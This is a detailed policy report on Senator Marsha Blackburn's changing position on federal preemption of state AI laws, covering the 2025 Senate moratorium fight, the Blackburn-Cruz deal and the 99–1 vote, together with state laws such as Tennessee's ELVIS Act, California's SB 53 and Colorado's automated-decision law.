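# Senator Marsha Blackburn's changing position on federal preemption of state AI laws

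## What preemption is and which state laws were at stake

In July 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the Senate vote that removed from a budget bill a ban on states enforcing their AI laws. In March 2026, she released a draft federal statute, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, and presented it as one national rulebook to replace a patchwork of state laws. Whether her second position contradicts the first depends a good deal on how each proposal would have displaced state law and which state laws it would have reached.

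### Blackburn's offices and constituency

By November 2026 Blackburn had spent nearly eight years in the US Senate, after 16 in the House of Representatives and four in the Tennessee Senate, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026). She sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the chamber's technology legislation, and chairs the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In August 2025, a month after the vote on the ban on state AI laws, she entered the race for governor of Tennessee, which she won in November 2026. She must resign her Senate seat to take office. For most of the period in question, she was writing federal law that would override state laws while running for governor.

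Blackburn represents Tennessee, which has an unusual stake in AI. Its music industry supports more than 61,617 jobs and adds $5.8 billion to the state's economy, according to *PHOTOS* (2024), the Tennessee Governor's Office release on the signing of the state's voice-cloning law. Singers and songwriters earn their living from voices and styles that software can now imitate, so Blackburn has sponsored the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would create a national right against unauthorized digital replicas. Her other long-running cause is child safety online. In 2021 she was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that took testimony from Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's research on teenagers. The following year she introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. If Congress preempts state laws in these areas, musicians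 and parents could both lose state protections.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for Congress, distinguishes preemption that Congress or a federal agency states explicitly from preemption that a court infers.

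In *express preemption*, Congress states in the statute itself that it intends to override state law. The 1978 law that deregulated air travel, for example, forbade states to enforce laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, so a state could not cap fares.

Courts infer preemption in two situations. *Field preemption*, according to Duke University (2022), arises when federal legislation is so complete that it leaves states nothing to add, or when the federal interest in a subject is dominant. *Conflict preemption*, which is more common, arises when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when it can obey both but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. The standard example of obstruction is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Federal safety rules in the 1980s let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, including airbags. A driver hurt in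 a 1987 Honda without an airbag sued under local negligence law, arguing that the car should have had one. Honda could have complied with both laws by fitting airbags, but the Supreme Court threw out the suit because a duty to fit them would have defeated the federal decision to let carmakers choose.

Federal laws also differ in whether they let states go further. A federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets states protect people more strongly. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and most states have set a higher one. A federal *ceiling* stops states from exceeding the federal standard. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, states may not impose requirements on slaughterhouses that add to or differ from the federal ones, and in 2012 the Supreme Court used that provision to strike down California's stricter rules on pigs too sick to walk. Congress does not always have to write a ceiling into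 the text. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), an earlier edition of the primer, lists state laws that the Court has found to obstruct federal goals, including some that exceeded a level Congress had meant as a maximum.

Congress can limit preemption with a *savings clause*, a provision stating which laws a statute leaves in force. Duke University cautions that how much the clause saves depends heavily on its exact words. In *Geier*, the federal car-safety statute had a savings clause under which meeting a federal standard did not excuse a carmaker from liability at common law (the judge-made law of negligence and similar wrongs). The Court held that the clause preserved such suits in general, but not one that conflicted with a federal rule. So even if a senator is right that a bill's savings clause covers a state law, a court may still find that law preempted.

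Savings clauses in AI bills often protect *generally applicable law*, meaning law that covers conduct of all kinds, such as fraud or negligence. People disagree about whether the phrase includes laws written with AI in mind, and the answer could determine whether some of the state laws below are preempted.

A *moratorium* bars states from enforcing a class of laws for a fixed number of years without putting federal rules in their place. In 1998, for example, Congress barred states from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years and did not create a federal tax to replace them. Congress repeatedly renewed the ban and made it permanent in 2016, so a moratorium can outlast its original term. The provision that Blackburn helped to remove in 2025 was a moratorium.

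Like a moratorium, a federal standard that replaces state rules blocks the state law, but it also gives companies federal duties. The two have much the same effect on a state attorney general who wants to bring a case under state law. They may be very different for the person harmed, provided that the federal duties cover the same harm and somebody enforces them. A bill can also combine weak federal duties with a broad preemption clause, in which case it would work much like a moratorium with no end date.

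### The ELVIS Act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, which Governor Bill Lee signed in March 2024, gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. It extended a 1984 statute, chiefly by adding voice, which it defines to include a simulation. Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024), a person can sue anyone who publishes their voice or likeness knowing that the person did not authorize it. They can also sue anyone who knowingly distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce an identifiable individual's voice or likeness without permission. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on an artist's behalf. News, commentary, satire and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

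The act has been in force since July 1, 2024. It does not use the term "artificial intelligence", and its provision on tools covers any "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device". Yet the Tennessee Governor's Office announced it as the first law in the nation to address AI's effect on the music industry. A lawyer defending the act against a federal preemption clause would cite the text to argue that it is ordinary property law, while an opponent would cite the announcement to argue that it regulates AI.

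### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, regulates only AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country.

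The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who warn of dangers. Only the state attorney general can seek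 civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

SB 53 was written with federal preemption in mind. One clause says the act does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true without the clause. Another lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. The act also preempts any rule on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

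California's SB 53 leaves AI companies to design their own safety practices and gives the state some means of checking them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a federal statute that displaced SB 53 would probably displace those as well. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), an announcement of November 18, sets out recommendations for the state to write the safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These proposals would need legislation, which a federal ceiling would block in addition to displacing SB 53.

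### Colorado's law on high-risk AI

Arguments from early 2026 about Colorado's AI law concern a statute that has since been replaced. The original, SB 24-205 of 2024, required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination when using "high-risk" systems, the kind that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators first set it to begin in February 2026 and then postponed it to June 30. On April 27 a federal court blocked enforcement while a lawsuit went ahead, as Scace (2026) recounts in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had no plans to enforce it that summer in any case, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, before the 2024 act had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189.

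The new law has a narrower aim. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes duties that are mostly to inform people. From January 1, 2027, a business must give notice when it uses automated decision-making technology to materially influence a decision about someone's employment, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. If the decision goes against the person, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

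Colorado's law is not weaker in every respect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that it has no exemption for small organizations and covers tools that merely guide or assist a decision, while California's rules on the same subject take effect the same day but apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment. In late October, Colorado's detailed regulations were still in draft, and the US Chamber of Commerce was asking for at least twelve months between the final rules and any obligation to follow them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

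### Chatbots and minors

The rules on companion chatbots, products that hold continuing, humanlike conversations with their users, are the part of state AI law most open to the description "patchwork". Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, as the first comprehensive state effort to regulate them for minors. By September, twelve states had companion-chatbot laws. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine were due to start in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. Ten add protections for minors, typically against sexual content and emotional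 manipulation.

Outside their shared core, the state chatbot laws differ, sometimes in ways that affect how a company builds its product. Colorado and Georgia require providers to make reasonable efforts to estimate a user's age, though Georgia only where the risk of sexual content warrants it. Most of the other states apply their rules for minors when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion bot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation.

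California and New York, the two largest states to act, have since gone further. In September Newsom signed a law under which chatbot developers must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. On October 28 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to under-18s, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the bot is a real person with feelings. The ban takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). More laws are likely to follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in 2026.

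Tennessee's own AI legislation is modest so far. Since July 1, 2026, its SB 1580 has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

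## The 2025 moratorium and the exemptions she negotiated, then rejected

On May 12, 2025, the House Commerce Committee introduced a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). It was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Donald Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The package was a *reconciliation* bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. Under the Byrd Rule, however, reconciliation bills can't include provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. A ban on enforcing state AI laws has no obvious connection with the budget, so its Senate supporters had to find a way to connect the two.

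The ban went through four public versions by the end of June, and Blackburn privately proposed a fifth. All four public versions would have barred states and localities from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI. They differed mainly in how long the ban lasted, which laws were exempt and what a state would lose by refusing.

| Version | Length | Exempt state laws | Cost to a state of refusing |
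|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May | 10 years | Criminal laws and laws that make AI easier to deploy, among others | No option to refuse |
| Cruz's rewrite, June 5 | 10 years | Laws that make AI easier to deploy; generally applicable law | Federal broadband grants, with the ban still in force |
| Cruz's revision, June 25 | 10 years | Much the same | A share of $500 million in new money; older grants in dispute |
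| Blackburn's private proposal, reported June 26 | 2 years | Existing state AI laws; rules on civil torts; children's online safety laws | No change reported |
| Blackburn-Cruz deal, June 29 | 5 years | As in Cruz's versions, but with child-safety and likeness laws named and a new burden test | A share of $500 million in new money; older grants in dispute |

### A ban attached to broadband grants

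Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to the budget through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. Under the June 5 text, reproduced in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), a state that enforced its AI laws could receive no further BEAD money, and the Commerce Department could take back what it had already awarded.

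In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a Center for American Progress report, Alvarez (2025) argues that the ban's link to BEAD was weak, because a state that gave up its grants would still have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Cruz also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. Alvarez says the Senate version could have blocked, for example, a Utah statute that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

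The ban covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". Cruz's text defined the last category to include any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that issues a score or recommendation to materially influence a human decision. The ban would therefore have covered a bank's credit-scoring formula as well as chatbots and image generators.

On a literal reading, the exemption in Cruz's June 5 text for "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law" protected almost nothing. The text joined its conditions for exemption with "and", so a generally applicable law also had to have the primary purpose and effect of helping to deploy AI or streamlining official procedures for it. Negligence law has no such purpose. Under the deal Blackburn later negotiated, a law could qualify either by helping to deploy AI or by being generally applicable.

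After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, raised concerns about the June 5 version, Cruz revised it on June 25. He now called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tied it to $500 million in new BEAD money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Cruz said a state could keep enforcing its AI laws by declining the new money.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concluded that states could lose much more than the new money. If a state took that money and then broke the moratorium, even unintentionally, the Commerce Department could take back all of its BEAD grants, because the clause on withdrawing money covered grants of any date. A state that declined the new money was safer, but the department might still withdraw its older grants for some other reason, such as poor performance, and attach the moratorium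 when it awarded the money again. Split evenly among fifty states, the new money came to about $10 million each and the existing program to about $850 million. Few states could afford to risk the larger sum, though a state might well give up $10 million to keep its AI laws.

AI companies could probably have enforced the moratorium themselves. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) compares it with the 1978 statute that deregulated air travel. Courts have read that statute's similar wording as allowing private companies to sue. An AI company that expected a state to sue it could have asked a federal court to rule first, or waited for the lawsuit and raised the moratorium as a defense.

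### Blackburn's counterproposal

Blackburn publicly opposed the moratorium for most of June. On June 18 she appeared at a briefing with Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and the attorneys general of both their states. She argued that states needed to be free to protect their citizens, and she also objected to the procedure. "This is not the type of thing that we put into reconciliation bills," she said, according to Broadband Breakfast.

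Her vote was valuable to both sides. Axios (2025) calculated that removing the provision would take four Republican votes if every Democrat voted for removal. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* counted three Republicans who had declared their opposition to the provision: Blackburn, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Josh Hawley of Missouri. If Cruz won her over, the provision would be much harder to remove.

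On June 26, Axios reported that she had privately offered Cruz terms under which the pause would last two years. It would exempt laws on children's online safety, regulations on civil torts (wrongs such as negligence, for which a person can sue), and existing state AI laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

This proposal would have protected the ELVIS Act more securely than the deal she struck three days later, because it exempted laws already in force. Tennessee would not have had to show that the act was generally applicable or that it treated AI companies fairly. States that had not yet legislated would have fared worse. A two-year pause starting in July 2025 would have run until July 2027, and California enacted SB 53, its transparency law for the largest AI developers, in September 2025. Unless a court treated SB 53 as a tort or child-safety law, which seems unlikely, California could have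 enforced it only by refusing the federal conditions.

Blackburn's spokesperson told Axios that the senator still opposed Cruz's provision, did not plan to offer her own version as an amendment, and wanted to avoid blocking states from "standing in the gap without a national standard in place". Yet the terms Axios described did not include a national standard. So by late June Blackburn was willing, at least as a negotiating position, to accept a short moratorium without one if the laws she cared about most were exempt.

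### The five-year deal

Blackburn and Cruz announced an agreement on Sunday, June 29, the day before the Senate began voting on amendments. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reported that the deal set a five-year pause and kept the $500 million condition. Axios reported that Blackburn dropped her planned amendment to remove the moratorium. She said in a statement that she was "pleased" that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals from the unintended consequences of AI".

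The Congressional Record (2025) prints the amendment in full, under both senators' names. A state could go on applying a requirement to AI if the requirement came from "a generally applicable law or regulation". The amendment then gave examples:

- laws on unfair or deceptive practices;
- laws on child online safety and child sexual abuse material;
- rights of publicity, meaning a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, and protection of "name, image, voice, or likeness";
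- the common law.

The examples were followed by a qualification that the law had to be one that "may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," AI models and systems "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes of the law or regulation". Cruz's June 5 text did not include this qualification.

### The ELVIS Act under the burden test

If the deal had become law and Tennessee had taken the new money, a voice-cloning app maker sued by a singer under the ELVIS Act would have raised the moratorium as a defense.

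The app's maker would first argue that the pause covered the act. That argument looks strong because the app fits the amendment's definition of an AI system, which is software that runs on AI, and the act makes the maker liable for distributing it. The singer might reply that the amendment stopped only states from enforcing laws, while this was a private lawsuit. The amendment did not define enforcement, but it listed "civil liability" among the requirements that needed an exemption, and it specifically exempted common law, which people enforce mostly by suing one another. Neither would have needed an exemption if the pause had not covered private lawsuits.

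The singer would therefore need the exemption. The ELVIS Act does nothing to help companies deploy AI, so it would have to qualify as a generally applicable law. Under the earlier texts, a company could have argued that the act was not generally applicable because the governor had announced it as an AI law. The deal helped Tennessee by naming voice and likeness laws as examples of generally applicable laws, which made that argument much harder.

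The company's better argument was that the act failed the burden test, but it would first have to persuade the court that the test applied to voice and likeness laws. The wording of the test comes straight after "a body of common law", and a court might read it as limiting only that phrase. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a further LawAI commentary published on the night of the deal, thought this reading would probably fail. A comma separates the test from the list, which suggests that it applies to every item. Congress would also have had little reason to attach the test to common law alone, because common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI in particular.

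The court would then have to decide whether the act placed an "undue or disproportionate" burden on AI. Arnold and Bullock thought the burden was probably disproportionate, because the act almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, and AI companies would bear almost all of its effects. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely go unprotected.

Arnold and Bullock's argument depends on judging whether the burden is disproportionate by comparing AI companies with everybody else. Tennessee would want to compare the burden with the act's purpose. The amendment referred to a law's "broader underlying purposes", and the act burdens other developers little because it forbids only tools whose primary purpose is to imitate identifiable people without permission. Tennessee would also have a stronger case when a singer sued the person who published an imitation,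 since that part of the act applies whatever technology the publisher used. That defense is weaker in a suit against a toolmaker, because software that clones voices is now nearly always AI. And since the amendment used the word "or", the company could win by showing that the burden was either undue or disproportionate.

No court ruled on the clause, so LawAI's conclusion remains a prediction. But Blackburn's exemption would have been a poor one even if Tennessee was right, because a company could have forced the state or the singer to litigate the meaning of "disproportionate" before a court considered whose voice the company had copied. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a release from Cantwell's side of the committee, also said that states, parents and consumers would have to prove that a law passed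 the test. The amendment did not say who had to prove what, so a court would have had to settle that too.

Child-safety laws had the same weakness. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quotes a coalition of more than 130 organizations, which pointed out that states had written many of these laws in response to problems that algorithms and AI created. Such laws burden AI systems "by design". For example, a rule that a chatbot must tell a child it is not human burdens only chatbot providers. A law would therefore be more likely to fail the test if the state had aimed it precisely at an AI harm.

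### The case for the deal

R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* gives the best defense of the exemption. The institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable law, including consumer protection, civil rights and common law, and that the deal only named a few examples. It did not think the burden clause created a large loophole. If anything, it expected states to abuse the exemption to pass laws that "regulate AI without calling it such".

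That last worry is reasonable, as the wording of the ELVIS Act shows. But the institute did not analyze the clause's grammar or apply it to a particular statute. And if earlier versions already spared generally applicable law, the burden test could only remove protection. The labor federation AFL-CIO made this objection on June 30, when it called the deal "dangerously worse than the original version" in one respect, because companies could now use the test even against long-standing common law. The AFL-CIO was right about the text, since the test applied to common law whichever way a court read the comma.

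Cruz defended the deal on the Senate floor after it collapsed. According to the Congressional Record, he said that it had protected children and the rights of creative artists, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before. He did not mention the burden clause. He attributed the opposition to "outside interests", including China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien (2025) note in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the moratorium.

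Cruz's larger case for the moratorium did not depend on the exemptions. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how his company would comply with them. Anyone who accepts that argument would want exemptions to be narrow, since each state law that survives adds to the rules companies must follow. Blackburn and Cruz could agree on a text partly because it left open how much state law would survive.

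### The withdrawal

Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the agreement lasted less than a day. LawAI published its analysis at 9:55 on Sunday night. By Monday many organizations had publicly opposed the deal, including some that represented the people it was supposed to protect. The Kids Code Coalition called the amendment "fundamentally flawed". Songwriters of North America objected to the compromise and to any moratorium. The Tech Oversight Project accused Congress of "AI amnesty", a phrase Blackburn has also used. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis told Bannon's audience that tech lobbyists had put in a "semi-truck sized" loophole.

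Blackburn withdrew her support on Monday, June 30. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) gives her statement in full. She thanked Cruz for trying but called the current language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and said it could "allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and an online privacy framework, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

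On the Senate floor, Blackburn cited "problems with the language". She regretted that the negotiators had not found a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general, and she mentioned House members who had raised concerns. She did not say which words were unacceptable or why she had welcomed the same language the day before. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* reports that she did not explain why the deal had fallen apart when Politico asked her.

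The burden clause is the most likely reason she dropped the exemption. Axios reported that the pushback focused on the clause. Critics showed on Sunday night and Monday that the exemption might fail, and she dropped it on Monday. But the clause does not fully explain her decision, because she could have asked Cruz to delete it. When Axios asked whether the two were still negotiating over the text, her spokesperson said that she now supported removing the provision altogether. Even a perfectly written exemption would not have met her condition, because Congress would still not have passed KOSA or a privacy law.

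Political pressure may also have played a part. Seventeen Republican governors had written to Congress against the moratorium, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led them, afterwards credited Blackburn with "leading the charge" against it. Blackburn was about five weeks from entering a race for governor. She did not publicly connect her candidacy to her position on the moratorium, which she had opposed well before the deal.

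### The 99–1 vote

Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Blackburn and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, joined them on Monday evening, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The amendment that reached the floor, under Blackburn's and Cantwell's names, contained a single instruction: "Strike section 40012."

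The Senate took up the moratorium after 4 a.m. on July 1, near the end of an all-night session. Cruz withdrew the compromise. He said many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote and suggested the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, and the amendment passed 99 to 1. Cruz voted with her. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote against. Trump signed the bill on July 4 without the moratorium.

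The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about preemption. Cruz, who had written the Senate's version, voted to remove it, so at least one of the 99 still favored the policy. He claimed that the deal "would have passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. This can't be tested, and Johnson and Hawley had opposed the earlier text, but the arithmetic makes it plausible that some form of the moratorium would have survived. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, also warns against reading the result as near-unanimous opposition to a ban on state AI laws. She attributes the defeat to the way Cruz had to contort the provision to fit the reconciliation rules. The roll call does establish that, once Blackburn had left the deal, almost no one thought the moratorium was worth defending on the record.

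### The condition she set

In her June 30 statement, Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had acted, and she described the legislation she wanted from Congress as "federally preemptive". She would have had no reason to ask for such legislation if she believed that AI regulation belonged to the states, so her statement was not a general defense of states' rights.

She had named the same two pieces of legislation on Sunday, when she supported the deal. In that statement, which The Hill quotes, she said she looked forward to working with Cruz "in the coming months" to hold technology companies accountable, including by passing KOSA and an online privacy framework. She was then willing to accept the moratorium first, with federal protections possibly to follow, but by Monday she insisted that the protections come first. The order matters because a moratorium gives companies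 what they want from Congress at the outset, which weakens their reason to accept federal duties later.

In her speech before the vote, Blackburn gave another reason to insist on that order. She said the Senate had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", citing its failure to pass online privacy legislation, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas, and the COPIED Act on tracing the origin of digital content. Meanwhile, the states had acted to protect children online and entertainers' voices and likenesses. If Congress was that ineffective, a state that suspended its laws in exchange for a promise of federal ones could wait all five years and get none.

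The condition was imprecise. KOSA covers online platforms' duties to minors, and a privacy framework would govern personal data. Neither would have replaced California's rules on catastrophic risk or Colorado's on automated decisions, so it is unclear why passing them should have entitled Congress to block those laws. The word "like" suggests that Blackburn meant them as examples, and the different list in her floor speech supports that reading. She did not say how much federal law would be enough, or whether states should be allowed to go beyond it.

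## What she meant by "AI amnesty" and by "one federal rulebook"

By the end of 2025, Blackburn's slogans on state AI laws were opposition to "AI amnesty" and support for "one federal rulebook". Neither slogan was originally hers. Campaigners had used the first against a deal she co-wrote, and the second echoed Trump, who was then preparing an executive order against state AI laws.

### Where "AI amnesty" came from

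The phrase spread on June 30, 2025, the day after Blackburn and Cruz announced their five-year moratorium. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, called the agreement a "terrible deal" and said Congress should encourage "more oversight, not AI amnesty". Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show, *War Room*, to call their senators and stop an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). By Davis's own count, 3,000 people contacted senators' offices 9,000 times (Nguyen, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*).

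It is unclear who coined "AI amnesty". A week earlier, Davis had complained on the same show that the government had given technology companies "section 230 immunity and antitrust amnesty", according to RedState (2025). Section 230 is the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Davis may have adapted "AI amnesty" from that complaint, but the Tech Oversight Project could have come up with the phrase independently.

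The word "amnesty" doesn't fit very well literally, because an amnesty forgives past offenses and the moratorium would mainly have limited what states could enforce in future. But it would also have covered laws already in force, and a coalition quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* feared that companies would use it in lawsuits already under way. "Immunity" would have been more accurate, but "amnesty" had an advantage with an audience of Republican activists because it was a term of abuse in arguments over immigration.

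Blackburn did not use the phrase "AI amnesty" in her statement withdrawing from the deal or in the op-ed she published a week later. Her earliest known use of it is in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), her Senate office's December 19 announcement of her bill, though she may have said it before. In the same announcement, Bannon credits her with leading "the movement to defeat the AI amnesty push" in the budget bill. He does not mention that she was one of its authors for a weekend. Bannon told Nguyen that he had called Blackburn on the Monday morning and promised his audience's support if she refused to compromise. Her spokesperson disputed that he had persuaded her to back out.

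Blackburn uses "AI amnesty" in a fairly definite sense, to mean displacing state laws without imposing federal duties. She contrasts it with "federal standards and protections to solve the patchwork of state laws", and she accepts displacing state law if Congress puts protections in its place. By that definition, her June deal was also an amnesty, at least for any state law that its exemptions did not cover.

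### The attempt to use the defense bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025. They chose the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, because Congress almost always passes it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports that on November 18 Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and wrote that "overregulation by the States" threatened growth.

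Nobody outside the negotiations had seen the proposal, so it was hard to judge. MacKenzie, in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, noted that neither chamber had put preemption into the version of the bill it passed, and that Scalise had released no text or outline. The provision might have been another moratorium or might have come with federal rules. Opponents assumed it was a moratorium. In *ALERT* (2025), the Tech Oversight Project reused its phrase and warned that "Americans cannot afford AI amnesty". The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) said the provision would create a "regulatory vacuum". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, complained that preemption "takes away our sovereignty", according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*.

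On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, but he was still looking for another place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

The Republicans who had opposed the moratorium in June did not agree on what should follow it. Blackburn's spokesperson told Fox News that the senator wanted a federal framework designed to "protect children, consumers, creators, and conservatives" and would keep working with both chambers on "federal standards to govern the virtual space". Josh Hawley agreed that Congress should create one standard and suggested it start by banning chatbots for minors. Ron Johnson doubted that Congress would write anything he could support, and said, "I think we'd be far better off if we passed a lot fewer laws."

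Some people outside the party had reached the same position. In its *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* (2025), the center-left think tank Third Way agreed with Trump that AI development should have one federal standard, but said that both the defense-bill provision and a leaked draft of Trump's executive order had "missed the mark".

### Her argument

Blackburn explained her reasoning most fully in a July 7, 2025, op-ed, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. She wrote that Congress had failed to pass national standards for AI, and that states had stepped in to stop technology companies from exploiting their residents. She argued that a moratorium would have prevented states from doing this while Congress had no alternative in place. Until Congress passes preemptive protections of its own, she wrote, "these states have every right to take action to protect their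 residents."

This argument excludes any moratorium, however short or carefully drafted, because a moratorium comes before federal rules. It allows preemption once Congress has passed the protections, because the states then no longer have that reason to step in. On October 16, a month before Trump's November post, Blackburn told a CNBC event that moving forward with a federal preemption standard was "imperative", according to her office's *Blackburn to CNBC* (2025). In the same interview, she said that states had to keep "standing in the gap until such time that Congress will say no" to the technology platforms.

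Congress has mostly failed to act on AI. It did pass the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. Older federal laws also apply. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company for deceiving its customers, whatever technology the company uses. But none of these laws specifies how a developer must test a model or what a chatbot may say to a child. Republicans who disagreed about the moratorium accepted Blackburn's view that Congress had failed to act. Everett's *AI regulation delays plague Congress* (2025) quotes Mike Rounds of South Dakota as saying that states wanted to legislate "because Congress is slow in getting something done for the country".

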